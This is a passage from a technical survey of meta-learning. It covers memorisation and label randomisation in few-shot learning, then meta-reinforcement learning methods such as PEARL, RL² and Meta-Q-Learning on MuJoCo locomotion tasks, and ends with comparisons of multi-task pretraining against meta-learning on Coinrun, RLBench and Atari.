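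On the pose task, where ten units make a full turn, this version lowered MAML's mean squared error from 5.39 to 2.26 and the CNP's from 8.48 to 2.89. If the angles are evenly spread, always answering 5 would give an error of about 8.3, so the plain CNP had learned nothing useful for new objects. Ordinary regularisation helped much less; weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, lowered the CNP's error only to 6.86. With an error of 2.26, the regularised MAML still typically misses by about 54 degrees, so it adapts but is far from accurate.

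The penalty needs tuning. If $\beta$ is too small, the network memorises, and if it is too large, the network can't store what it needs for any task. Training error doesn't indicate the right value, because the networks that memorised poses had lower training error than those that adapted. Yin and colleagues chose $\beta$ on separate validation tasks.

They also derive a bound on the error for new tasks. For an error between 0 and 1, it is at most the average training error plus

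$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(K-1)}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(n-1)}}\right)\sqrt{D_{KL}+\log\tfrac{n(K+1)}{\delta}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of training tasks and $K$ here is the number of query examples in each. The formula explains why a smaller $D_{KL}$ should help. As a guarantee it is weak: with 50 tasks, 15 query examples and $\delta=0.05$, it exceeds 1 unless $D_{KL}$ is below about 2, which is tiny for a network with thousands of weights. The case for the method rests on the experiments.

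Pan and colleagues propose pushing the adapted weights of different tasks apart, since memorisation leaves them almost identical. They report gains of about 36% on Omniglot with fixed labels, though their test set for one of the two methods they studied had only 23 characters. Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma (2024), in *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting*, add random noise to the gradients so that training is less likely to settle on a memorising solution. The noise makes that solution harder to reach, but it still has the lowest training loss.

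### Randomising the labels

Rajendran and colleagues change the tasks without changing the network. Their meta-augmentation alters only the labels, using one random key $\varepsilon$ for the whole task, whereas ordinary data augmentation alters the inputs and keeps the labels.

In the pose problem, the key is a number added to every angle in both the support set and the query set. The same picture of a chair might then have the answer 20 degrees in one task and 110 degrees in another. The network can recognise the chair and still not know the answer until it has found the shift in the support set. If each combination of input and new label corresponds to only one key, the uncertainty about the label rises by exactly the entropy of the key:

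$$H(Y'\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)+H(\varepsilon)$$

With four equally likely shifts, the network must extract at least two bits from the support set. Label shuffling is a special case of the same idea, although this exact formula does not apply to it. There are 120 ways to number five classes, and the frog gets each number in 24 of them. For any one query, shuffling therefore adds at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits.

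To measure how much shuffling matters, they trained on miniImageNet in three ways: with fixed groups of five classes and fixed label numbers, with the same groups but shuffled label numbers, and in the usual way, with new groups drawn every time. These are the 5-way 1-shot accuracies in percent.

| Method | Fixed groups and numbers | Fixed groups, shuffled numbers | New groups each time |
|---|---|---|---|
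| MAML | 30.2 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
| Prototypical Networks | 32.5 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Matching Networks | 33.8 | 33.8 | 39.8 |

Most of MAML's improvement comes from shuffling. The other two methods gain nothing from it, because they compare images with the support set and never attach a class to a permanent number. They still do badly with fixed groups, probably because they learn to separate each class from only four others. A poor score on fixed tasks can therefore have causes other than memorisation.

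Fixed labels do not always reduce accuracy much. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, MAML scored 98.1% with fixed labels and 98.7% when labels varied between tasks, as is usual. Rajendran and colleagues attribute the small difference to the large number of training characters. They also kept the version of each network that did best on validation tasks, which may have been saved before the network memorised the labels.

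The pose results from Rajendran and colleagues weaken the original comparison. Removing weight decay from MAML lowered its error from 5.39 to 3.74, so a poorly tuned baseline may account for more than half of the advantage that Yin and colleagues reported. Randomising the angles then lowered the error to 2.34 without any information penalty. Rajendran and colleagues also had difficulty reproducing the 2.26 that Yin and colleagues reported, even with the published code and settings that Yin's group suggested.

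Meta-augmentation needs tuning as well. MAML did best with two possible shifts, and it could not fit even the training tasks when shifts were drawn from a continuous range. The task must also still make sense after its labels are changed. Shifting an angle is harmless because the reference pose was arbitrary, but randomly changing a prescription would teach the system to prescribe incorrectly.

### Counting objects without being told which

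In the pose problem, a system that fails to adapt scores badly on new objects. If the task can be inferred from the test inputs too, such a system can still score well. FSC-147, for example, is a few-shot counting benchmark with 6,135 photographs of 147 kinds of object. Each photograph comes with boxes around three example objects, and the system has to count all the objects of that kind. The kinds used for testing do not appear in training.

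Hobley and Prisacariu (2022), in *Learning to Count Anything*, built a counter that takes only the photograph, without the boxes marking example objects, and outputs one number. Its results were competitive with those of methods that use the boxes, although it struggled with very crowded pictures. *ABC Easy as 123* (2023) attributes the competitive results to the dataset, which has only one labelled kind of object per photograph. A system that counts whatever repeats will usually be right, so the boxes add little information.

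FSC-147 was still the standard benchmark in 2026, when many counters took the object's name as text instead of boxes. *Does it Really Count?* (Pacini, Ciampi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these counters in two ways. In one test, the counters had to count objects that were absent, so the right answer was zero. In the other, they had to count one kind of object at a time in 200 new photographs that each contained several kinds. Several counters with excellent scores on the standard benchmark did badly. One leading model gave higher counts for absent cigarettes than for blueberries that were present. Both tests require a counter to use the prompt, which FSC-147 does not.

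### Robots that can guess their instructions

Robot policies that follow written instructions face a similar problem, with the instruction in place of the support set. If every training scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, the words are redundant. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this with the same information measure. For the instruction $\ell$, the action $a$ and the camera view $v$,

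$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The right side, $H(\ell\mid v)$, is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the policy has seen the scene. If the scene makes the instruction predictable, this uncertainty is near zero, and the instruction can add almost no information about the action. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) shows that if $H(\ell\mid v)$ is at most $\epsilon$, the best policy that ignores language has a loss at most $\epsilon$ above that of the best policy that uses it.

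Lian and colleagues trained one policy with instructions and another without, and measured how often each completed its tasks, in percent.

| Benchmark | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

LIBERO Goal is the only one of the four LIBERO sets in which several tasks share the same scene, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, so the other sets hardly test whether a robot follows instructions.

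Lian and colleagues go further and conclude that standard policies often ignore language. The table is weaker evidence for that, because it compares two separately trained policies. The policy that received instructions must have used them on LIBERO Goal to score 97.4%.

Benchmarks for models that combine images and text divide the same way. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) separates tasks that are clear from the query alone, such as captioning a picture, from tasks that make sense only with examples, such as working out what an invented operator does. On standard datasets of the first kind, *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (2025) found that models performed almost the same with no examples, examples without their images, or four random examples.

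### Systems that use the examples first and the weights later

Memorisation can also replace an ability that the system already had. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of eight labelled Omniglot characters followed by a query. Each character always had the same label, and the query's class always appeared among the eight, so the network could either find the label in the sequence or recall it from its weights.

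Separate tests measured the network's ability to use the sequence, with new characters and fresh labels, and its ability to recall labels from its weights, with familiar characters missing from the sequence. The ability to use the sequence rose early in training, then gradually declined as the network stored more labels in its weights. Reassigning the labels in every sequence stopped recall from working, and all four network designs came close to 100% accuracy on new characters.

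When labels are permanent, whether a system appears to learn from examples can depend on how long it is trained. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) also uses fixed labels that permit both strategies. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) makes label permanence adjustable by setting the probability that a character keeps its label from one training step to the next.

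Some benchmarks do require the support set. In one test of language-like rules, every task has its own invented grammar, and 14 examples show what its symbols mean. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, found that a transformer answered 95% of new queries correctly with the examples and about 6% without them. But a model can rely on the examples without learning the rules behind them. The same transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% on queries of two symbols to 64.5% on queries of eight, even though it had trained on both lengths and could reproduce the examples almost perfectly.

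## Simulated locomotion tasks solved by a policy with memory

A simulated robot in the same position may have to run forward in one task and backward in another. Its current state therefore isn't enough to identify the task, whereas a photograph in FSC-147 is usually enough to identify what to count. The policy has to use recent experience as well, but it may need very little. Fakoor and colleagues found that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with a memory did about as well on these tasks as the leading meta-learning methods, without changing any weights on a new task.

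### The task families

These tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used six families of them, which Fakoor and colleagues then adopted. Each run lasts 200 time steps.

| Body | What differs between tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Run forward or backward | 2 |
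| Ant | Run forward or backward | 2 |
| Cheetah | Target speed | 100 for training, 30 for testing |
| Humanoid | Direction of running | 100 for training, 30 for testing |
| Ant | Location of a goal | 100 for training, 30 for testing |
| Walker | Body and physics parameters | 40 for training, 10 for testing |

Tasks in the first five families share the same physics and differ in reward, whereas the walker always has to move forward and its physics changes from task to task. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the walker in which 65 coefficients vary, including body mass and friction.

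The forward-or-backward task families have no new test tasks, because an agent practises both directions in training. At test time, the agent only has to work out which direction applies.

### What a few rewards reveal

The cheetah observes 17 numbers, which give the position, angle and velocity of its body parts, and controls six joints. Its reward at each step is its velocity in the rewarded direction minus a small penalty for using its joints. Suppose it moves forward at speed 1 and the penalty is 0.1. Its reward is 0.9 if the task is to run forward and −1.1 if the task is to run backward, so the agent can identify the task from a single reward. After that, it only has to choose between two gaits it learned in training. If it spends the first five of its 200 steps going the wrong way, it still has 195 in which to run the right way.

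A policy that sees only the current state can't do this. The physics is the same in both tasks, so the policy moves in the same way in both. With velocity $v$ and joint cost $c$, its average reward is

$$\tfrac12(v-c)+\tfrac12(-v-c)=-c$$

The velocity cancels out, and the best such a policy can do is stand still and score zero.

A target speed takes slightly longer to identify. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) gives the reward as $-|v-g|$ minus the joint cost, where $v$ is the cheetah's speed and $g$ is the target. If the cheetah runs at speed 1 and the first term is −0.5, the target is either 0.5 or 1.5. If it then speeds up to 1.2 and this term rises to −0.3, the target must be 1.5.

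On this task, a policy without memory can do fairly well by always running at the middle speed. If target speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 2, it misses the target by 0.5 on average and scores about −100 over 200 steps, not counting joint costs or the time needed to accelerate. If Raghu and colleagues used that range, their returns of −121 for ANIL and −139 for MAML are little evidence that either method adapted.

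### RL² and PEARL

*RL$^2$* (2016) uses a recurrent network as the policy. At each step, the network receives the current state, its previous action and reward, and a signal showing whether a run has just ended. Its internal state carries over between runs of the same task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights slowly during meta-training, and the network learns each new task quickly through changes in its internal state. The training objective is the total reward and doesn't specify what the network should remember.

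PEARL, the method of Rakelly and colleagues, separates working out the task from acting. A policy receives the current state and a task variable $z$, a short list of numbers. An inference network looks at each past transition $c_n$ (a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state) and outputs a normal distribution over $z$ with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$. PEARL multiplies these distributions:

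$$q(z\mid c_{1:N})\propto\prod_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal N(z;\mu_n,\sigma_n^2),\qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the result. Ten transitions that each have a variance of 1 give a combined variance of 0.1, so the estimate of the task narrows as experience accumulates. The order of the transitions makes no difference.

On a new task, PEARL proceeds as follows:

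1. Draw a value of $z$ from a standard normal distribution, which amounts to guessing the task.
2. Act on that guess for a whole run.
3. Use the run to update the distribution over $z$, draw a new value, and repeat.

The weights stay fixed throughout. During training, a penalty $\beta D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I))$ limits how much information $z$ can hold. It has the same form as the penalty that Yin and colleagues used to discourage memorisation, but it applies to what the policy learns from experience.

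Rakelly and colleagues report that PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less experience in meta-training than MAML, RL² and ProMP, a later gradient-based method. Its final returns were 50 to 100% higher in five of the six families. They also found that RL² did much better than earlier papers had reported, possibly because they used a better training algorithm and settings. Its earlier weak results may therefore have had little to do with recurrent policies.

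Guessing a task and acting on the guess matters most when rewards are rare. In another PEARL experiment, a point robot had to find a goal on a semicircle and received a reward only when it was close. PEARL began to adapt after about five runs on average, while a version that used a single best estimate of $z$ failed. The locomotion tasks, by contrast, give an informative reward at every step.

### Ordinary Q-learning with a context variable

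Fakoor and colleagues started from TD3, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience. TD3 trains a value function $q$, which predicts the future reward for taking action $u$ in state $x$, and a policy that chooses actions with high predicted value. They gave both a recurrent context variable $z$ as an extra input. The value function minimises its squared prediction error, averaged over the $n$ training tasks:

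$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb E_{D^k}\Big[\big(q(x,u,z)-r-\gamma\,q(x',u',z')\big)^2\Big]$$

This is the multi-task objective, where $D^k$ is the experience from task $k$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. Primes mark the next step.

TD3 with context earned returns comparable to PEARL's on the test tasks of Rakelly and colleagues, using the same test procedure. The results for MAML and PEARL came from that group's training logs. MAML and ProMP needed about 100 million time steps of training and still ended with much lower returns than PEARL.

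The memory in these experiments was short. Fakoor and colleagues used sequences of 10 to 25 steps for the recurrent network, and only 10 for the forward-or-backward cheetah task. They reset the context at the start of every run, so the agent had to identify the task again each time. By contrast, PEARL's final scores come from runs that follow two earlier runs on the same task.

Without the context variable, the same algorithm failed to learn. This is expected on the forward-or-backward tasks, where the rewards for the two directions cancel out. The result shows that an agent needs data from the new task to do well on these benchmarks, but it supports the claim that the agent can do well without changing its weights.

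The comparison with PEARL is more informative than the one with MAML, because MAML's low returns may be partly due to its training algorithm, which needs fresh experience for every update. PEARL and TD3 both reuse stored experience.

Another possible cause is that MAML tends to under-fit individual tasks. Fakoor and colleagues expect this under-fitting to grow with the size and number of MAML's inner steps. But under-fitting does no harm if the inner steps correct it, and none of the experiments separates its effect from that of the training algorithm.

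### Updating the weights as well

TD3 with context is only the first half of Meta-Q-Learning. The full method also changes the policy's weights on a new task, in two stages. It first trains on the new experience with a penalty for moving away from the meta-trained weights $\hat\theta$:

$$\max_\theta\ \ell^{\text{new}}(\theta)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

It then trains on stored experience from the old tasks, favouring transitions that resemble the new task. A simple classifier is trained to distinguish new transitions from old ones, and its output is used to weight each old transition by $\beta_i$, the odds that it came from the new task. Each run makes 5 to 10 updates on new data and 100 to 400 on old data.

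The spread of the weights also sets the strength of the penalty. For $m$ transitions,

$$\lambda=1-\frac1m\,\frac{\big(\sum_i\beta_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\beta_i^2}$$

If four old transitions all have the same weight, $\lambda$ is 0 and the policy can move freely from its starting point. If only one of them has any weight, there is less useful data, so $\lambda$ is 0.75 and the policy stays closer to its starting point.

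Fakoor and colleagues found that full Meta-Q-Learning matched or beat the existing methods on every task except the walker and the ant with a goal. In ablations that removed one part at a time, the weight updates raised returns on the forward-or-backward tasks and made results more consistent between training runs. Using old experience improved results beyond what new experience alone gave, while setting $\lambda$ automatically made only a minor difference. On the walker, the updates added little because the test bodies were so similar to the training bodies.

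Weight updates therefore help even on some standard tasks. But in the forward-or-backward tasks, the agent can't be learning a new task from them, since there are only two tasks and it has trained on both. Fakoor and colleagues suggest that the updates make up for performance lost when one policy has to handle several tasks.

The strongest evidence that weight updates help comes from tests at target speeds outside the training range. When training speeds ran from 0 to 2.5 and test speeds from 2.5 to 3, Meta-Q-Learning clearly beat PEARL, but the two methods differ in many ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the updates. A harder test isolates this effect by comparing Meta-Q-Learning to TD3 with context. Training speeds ran from 0 to 1.5 and test speeds again from 2.5 to 3. Meta-Q-Learning won by a large margin, although results varied widely between training runs. The classifier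 gave almost no weight to old experience, so the improvement must have come from the new task's data.

The size of that advantage depends on how the agents gather experience. With six runs on the new task, TD3 with context couldn't use the extra data because its memory was reset for each run. When the agents received 800 steps within one run, both did much worse and Meta-Q-Learning was only slightly ahead. A memory that carried over between runs might also have narrowed the gap.

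### Overlapping tasks and inconsistent tests

Fakoor and colleagues complain that earlier studies, including the original MAML paper, did not explicitly keep training and test tasks apart, so an agent may have practised a test task during training. They add that different versions of the simulator give different rewards for the same task, and that papers use different run lengths and allow different amounts of data for adaptation.

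These differences affect what a score means. In the cheetah tasks, Finn and colleagues allowed 20 runs, or 4,000 time steps, for each gradient step before scoring the adapted policy. Rakelly and colleagues scored PEARL after two runs, or 400 steps. Beck and colleagues count all rewards from the first step, so spending a whole run exploring greatly lowers a method's score under their procedure but not under Rakelly and colleagues'. The range of target speeds also differs, from 0 to 2 in the original MAML experiments and from 0 to 3 in those of Beck and colleagues.

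Fakoor and colleagues conclude from the success of TD3 with context that the training and test tasks are quite similar and that the benchmarks may be inadequate for evaluating meta-learning.

### Stronger recurrent policies

Their finding raised the question of whether recurrent policies had been underrated. Ni and colleagues surveyed earlier recurrent policies and found almost no two alike. They built their own from standard algorithms that reuse stored experience, with separate recurrent networks for the policy and the value function. A shared network failed even on simple tasks, apparently because the value function's gradients overwhelmed the policy's.

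Ni and colleagues compared this agent with *VariBAD* (2019), which trains a recurrent network to infer the task by reconstructing past and future transitions. The simple agent did better on the forward-or-backward cheetah task but worse on the ant and humanoid direction tasks. Its memory may not be the reason it did worse, because even when the agent didn't have to infer the task, the algorithms they used did worse on the ant and humanoid than the one VariBAD uses.

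On the target-speed task, lengthening the training sequences from 64 to 400 steps improved the average return only from −85.2 to −74.6. This fits the idea that the agent can find out most of what it needs early on.

Beck and colleagues considered the evidence for recurrent policies inconclusive. Ni and colleagues had compared their recurrent agent with only one specialised family of meta-learning methods, and had tuned it more than those methods. In their own experiments, Beck and colleagues tried five learning rates for every method, with three training runs each.

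Their best agent combined a recurrent network with a hypernetwork, which outputs the weights of another network. The recurrent network summarises the agent's experience, and the hypernetwork turns that summary into a policy that acts on the current state. The agent won by a wide margin on the cheetah and ant direction tasks and narrowly on target speed. On the walker, two methods that explicitly infer the task did slightly better.

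A plain recurrent policy was much weaker, partly because it received the current state only through its memory. Giving it the state directly was enough to match the best agent on the ant direction and target-speed tasks, even without a hypernetwork. Differences between papers depend heavily on network design, and small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference with only three training runs per setting.

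### Whether a changing memory is adaptation

Fakoor and colleagues describe TD3 with context as performing no adaptation, which is accurate if adaptation means changing the trained weights. But the agent does adapt in the broader sense that data from the new task changes its behaviour, since the rewards it has received cause it to turn round.

There is a good reason to prefer the broader sense: the line between weights and memory is partly a matter of bookkeeping. A hypernetwork produces new policy weights at every step, although its own weights stay fixed. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, go further and use a small network as the memory itself. With $M_t$ for that network's weights at time $t$ and $\eta_t$ for the step size, the agent updates it by gradient descent as it acts:

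$$M_t=M_{t-1}-\eta_t\nabla_M\,\tfrac12\lVert f_M(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2$$

where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are two learned summaries of the latest experience. If only weight changes count, METTA adapts and a recurrent policy doesn't, even though both use their memory for the same purpose.

Najar and colleagues also switched these updates off. Success fell sharply in a maze with a reward only at the goal and in a pushing task with a hidden target. It hardly changed in a set of robot-arm tasks with visible goals, where the agent only had to recognise the type of task. How much a changing memory helps can therefore depend on how much of the task is hidden.

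The objection to calling the use of memory "adaptation" is partly right. An agent that picks one of two gaits hasn't acquired a skill, and calling the choice "learning a new task" overstates it. But that is because the task requires so little, not because the agent uses memory. A recurrent network can in principle carry out a complicated learning procedure in its internal state, and gradient descent can be used just to select a direction, as may happen with ANIL on the forward-or-backward cheetah.

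### Optimal behaviour as inference

Some researchers would reject the contrast between inferring a task and learning it. If an agent knows which tasks are possible and how likely each one is, it can treat the current task as a hidden part of the state. It then keeps a belief $b_t(k)$, the probability that the current task is $k$, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(k)\propto b_0(k)\prod_{i<t}p(r_i,x_{i+1}\mid x_i,u_i,k)$$

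where $r_i$ is the reward after action $u_i$ in state $x_i$. The best action depends only on the current state and this belief. An ideal agent can therefore keep the same policy forever and change only its belief. On this view, a fixed network with a memory is the right kind of solution and not a way of avoiding the problem.

*Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) builds on this idea by training a network to predict a known description of the task and giving the policy the network's inferences. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes such methods as attempts to turn meta-learning into multi-task learning, an easier problem in which the agent knows the task.

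An agent that infers its task must still decide how to gather evidence. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) shows how meta-training can produce two kinds of agent. A Thompson-sampling agent draws a task from its belief and acts as if it were the true task, much as PEARL does. A Bayes-optimal agent takes into account what each action could reveal. In a grid with a hidden goal, the Thompson-sampling agent might walk to one corner and then cross the grid to another, while the Bayes-optimal agent plans a route that checks many likely squares. *VariBAD* comes close to Bayes-optimal behaviour on such a grid, and by the third run it does as well as an agent that knows the goal.

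Beck and colleagues found that their recurrent hypernetwork did even better on three grid problems, although it was trained only to maximize total reward. An agent can thus learn to infer tasks without an explicit objective to predict them. Adding such an objective lowered the hypernetwork's return on the one grid where they tried it.

If this view is right, two of the criticisms in *Meta-Q-Learning* need rewording. TD3 with context does adapt through its memory. It also isn't a clear case of success without meta-training, since RL² trains its recurrent policy for the same goal. The experiment is better described as a simple meta-learning method matching more elaborate ones.

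The criticism of the benchmarks still holds. Identifying one of two directions takes one bit of information, and identifying a target speed takes one number. A high score shows that an agent can find that bit or number and had already learned to run. It is little evidence that the agent could learn a complicated task from experience, or that its training algorithm is better than others at producing agents that can.

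Bayes' rule also limits inference to tasks that training has given some prior probability, because if $b_0(k)$ is zero, $b_t(k)$ stays zero whatever the agent observes. A neural network isn't an exact Bayesian and may generalise a little beyond its training tasks, but TD3 with context did poorly at speeds far outside the training range, which is consistent with this limit.

### The same tasks in 2026

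Researchers still use these tasks, though often alongside harder ones. Najar and colleagues tested METTA on the target-speed cheetah as well as on mazes and robot arms. On the cheetah, METTA earned high returns from the first run and stayed at about the same level in later ones, so the task can hardly measure improvement over several runs.

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) write in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that most meta-reinforcement learning research uses "toy problems" whose tasks are easy to generate. They made the walker family harder by changing the goal as well as the body. Their agents trained on 10,000 random bodies, but only with a reward for walking. In the test, the agents received new bodies and sometimes new rewards.

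A conventional meta-learning agent with a memory coped with new bodies when it was rewarded for walking, but failed to follow rewards for walking backward, crouching or walking in a crouch. The goal in training was always the same, so the agent had never needed the reward to work out what to do. A robot trained in scenes that each allow only one instruction likewise never needs the instruction. Adding more goals helps. In a simpler grid problem, Grigsby and colleagues found that agents handled new tasks well after training on a wide mixture of reward functions and environments.

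Their own method, MetaBFM, did learn to follow the new rewards. As well as training with the walking reward, it practises a wide range of behaviours without any external reward. Each behaviour corresponds to a list of numbers $z$ and is meant to maximise the reward $\phi(s)^\top z$, where $\phi(s)$ is a learned description of state $s$. On a new task, the agent finds the $z$ that best fits the rewards it has received:

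$$z^*=\arg\min_z\sum_i\big(r_i-\phi(s_i)^\top z\big)^2$$

MetaBFM then acts on $z^*$ without changing its weights. On the new goals, it kept improving well beyond the two runs per task it had in training. It also infers the task with fixed weights, so fixed weights alone do not explain why the conventional agent failed. MetaBFM could choose from a much wider range of behaviours than the conventional agent. When the reward was for walking, however, choosing a behaviour this way worked noticeably less well than conventional meta-learning.

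## Multi-task pretraining on unseen games and robot tasks

A simulated cheetah that has to run at a new speed can already run, so this task doesn't test whether an agent can quickly learn something new. Testing that requires a task the agent has never done. Several groups have built such tests from video games and simulated robot arms. In the broadest comparison so far, ordinary multi-task training followed by fine-tuning did at least as well as meta-learning.

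### Variations and new tasks

*On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) distinguishes tests on new tasks from tests on variations of a training task, which change only a setting such as the running direction or the amount of friction. In a new-task test, for example, a robot arm trained to pick up cups and pull a USB stick out of a computer might have to push buttons.

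In image classification, plain pretraining had caught up with meta-learning, but nobody had shown the same in reinforcement learning. They hypothesize that this is because image researchers test on new classes, while reinforcement learning researchers had mostly tested on task variations, which are easier.

In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) call the distinction between variations of one task and separate tasks arbitrary in theory but important in practice. Two levels of a platform game are formally two tasks, since their layout, physics and rewards differ a little, but few people would call an agent that plays both levels a multi-task agent.

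### How the comparison worked

Mandi and colleagues compared multi-task pretraining with PEARL, RL² and Reptile. PEARL and RL² keep their weights fixed on a new task and adapt through a context variable or a memory. Reptile trains on one task for $k$ steps, which takes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta_k$, and then moves the starting weights part of the way there:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\varepsilon(\theta_k-\theta)$$

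Reptile then repeats this with another task. If the number of inner steps, $k$, is 1, the update is a small ordinary gradient step on one task, and Reptile becomes multi-task training. Anything Reptile adds to multi-task training must therefore come from the inner steps after the first.

The multi-task baseline trains one policy on all the training tasks, then continues training it on a new task with the same learning algorithm. The table shows the three tests.

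| | Coinrun | RLBench | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differs between tasks | Colours and layout | Objects and goals | Visuals, controls and goals |
| Training tasks | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 10 robot tasks | Up to 10 games |
| Unseen test tasks | 20 levels | 5 robot tasks, held out one at a time | 5 games |
| Help on each test task | 2 million steps of practice | Practice, plus 0, 1 or 2 demonstrations | 100,000 steps of practice |
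| Meta-learning methods | Reptile, RL² | Reptile, PEARL | Reptile, PEARL |

Only Reptile appears in all three benchmarks. RL² needs fresh experience for every update and PEARL reuses stored experience, so neither works with the standard learning algorithm of every benchmark.

### Coinrun: new levels of one game

In Coinrun, the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. It is one of 16 games in Procgen, which all have randomly generated levels. Each agent trained for 100 million steps and then practised separately on each of the 20 test levels.

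The fine-tuned multi-task agent learned fastest and reached the highest reward, regardless of the number of training levels. Reptile's agent also improved with fine-tuning but stayed behind the multi-task agent. RL² did not improve on the new levels, although it had the same 2 million steps to gather experience in its memory.

Fine-tuning raised the agents' reward on the new levels, and they did not need to be trained to adapt for this to work. But it took two million steps per level, 5,000 times the 400 steps that PEARL received in the locomotion tests. The 20 levels together used 40 million steps, two-fifths of the pretraining budget. The result therefore applies to long fine-tuning and provides little evidence about learning from a few attempts.

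Weaker initial training may also explain part of the gap between Reptile and the multi-task agent after fine-tuning, but it can't explain all of it. With 10,000 training levels, Reptile's average reward on those levels was 5.3, compared with 7.5 for the multi-task agent. With 100 levels, the two were almost equal, at 9.5 and 9.7, but Reptile still did worse after fine-tuning.

Coinrun levels are variations by the study's own definition, since only colours and layouts change. Fine-tuning therefore won on variations too, which weakens the hypothesis that meta-learning looks good because it is tested on variations. What the agent can see may matter more, since a Coinrun screen shows the obstacles ahead, while the cheetah's state doesn't show which direction earns a reward.

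### RLBench: new jobs for a robot arm

RLBench has more than 100 tasks for a simulated robot arm that sees its surroundings through cameras and receives a reward only when it succeeds. Mandi and colleagues chose 11 tasks, held one out, and trained on the other 10 with five demonstrations of each. They repeated this for five different held-out tasks.

With no demonstrations of the new task, multi-task pretraining followed by fine-tuning did as well as Reptile on all five tasks, and much better than PEARL or an agent trained from scratch. One or two demonstrations helped the agent trained from scratch more than the pretrained agents, so pretraining partly replaced demonstrations.

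The multi-task agents' success rates before any fine-tuning, in percent, show how new each task really was.

| Held-out task | Success on the ten training tasks | Success on the held-out task |
|---|---|---|
| Push a button | 60.9 | 63.3 |
| Pick up a cup | 67.3 | 36.4 |
| Turn on a lamp | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| Take the lid off a saucepan | 64.6 | 0 |
| Pick up and lift a block | 65.3 | 0 |

The agent pushed the button about as reliably as it performed the tasks it had trained on. A task can therefore count as new and still require almost no adaptation. The agent almost never succeeded at first on the lamp, saucepan and block tasks, so any later success on them must have come from practice or demonstrations.

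The learning algorithm processes the scene in two stages. A coarse stage picks a region, and a fine stage zooms in to select exactly where to move. In fine-tuning on three held-out tasks, updating only the fine stage worked almost as well as updating both. Mandi and colleagues suggest that the coarse stage had already learned which things in a scene are objects to handle. This resembles feature reuse in image classifiers, where a new head is trained on top of a fixed body.

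### Atari: whole new games

The agents trained on up to ten Atari games and then had 100,000 steps on each of five others: Pong, Assault, Battle Zone, Ms. Pacman and Beam Rider. Mandi and colleagues averaged ten runs per game because the results varied so much.

Agents trained from scratch did about as well as pretrained ones. Pretraining with Reptile on ten games helped on Assault but hurt on Ms. Pacman and Beam Rider. Keeping only the multi-task agent's image-processing layers and resetting the others hardly changed its scores.

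Reptile and multi-task pretraining nearly tie here, but if neither beats training from scratch, the result cannot show which one transfers more. Mandi and colleagues acknowledge that ten games or robot tasks may be too few to learn features that transfer well.

In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called MR.Q on 200 tasks, including locomotion, manipulation, navigation and arcade games. The agent received a written instruction for each task and was trained partly to predict the next state and reward. They fine-tuned it separately on each of 28 unseen tasks. Its average normalised score was 0.13 before fine-tuning, 0.55 after 100,000 steps and 0.62 after 200,000.

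Most of that final score depended on practice with the new task. The experiment can't show how much pretraining sped up this learning, because it compared MR.Q only with Newt, another pretrained multi-task agent, whose score rose from 0.09 to 0.55. It also didn't include a meta-trained agent. It does show that multi-task pretraining followed by fine-tuning remains a serious approach in 2026, now on a much broader set of tasks.

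### Whether the comparison was fair to PEARL

PEARL's performance barely changed as it gathered experience on unseen robot tasks and games, but the study's design gave it little chance to do better.

Mandi and colleagues assume that one observation identifies the agent's task, which their multi-task baseline requires because it receives no task label. Pong and Breakout, for example, look different from the first frame. PEARL's context is therefore redundant during training, like an instruction that a robot can guess from the scene. PEARL's penalty for storing information in the context also pushes it toward leaving the context empty.

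Mandi and colleagues attribute PEARL's initial success on the robot tasks to pretraining, because it began each task at about the same level as the multi-task and Reptile agents and then did not improve.

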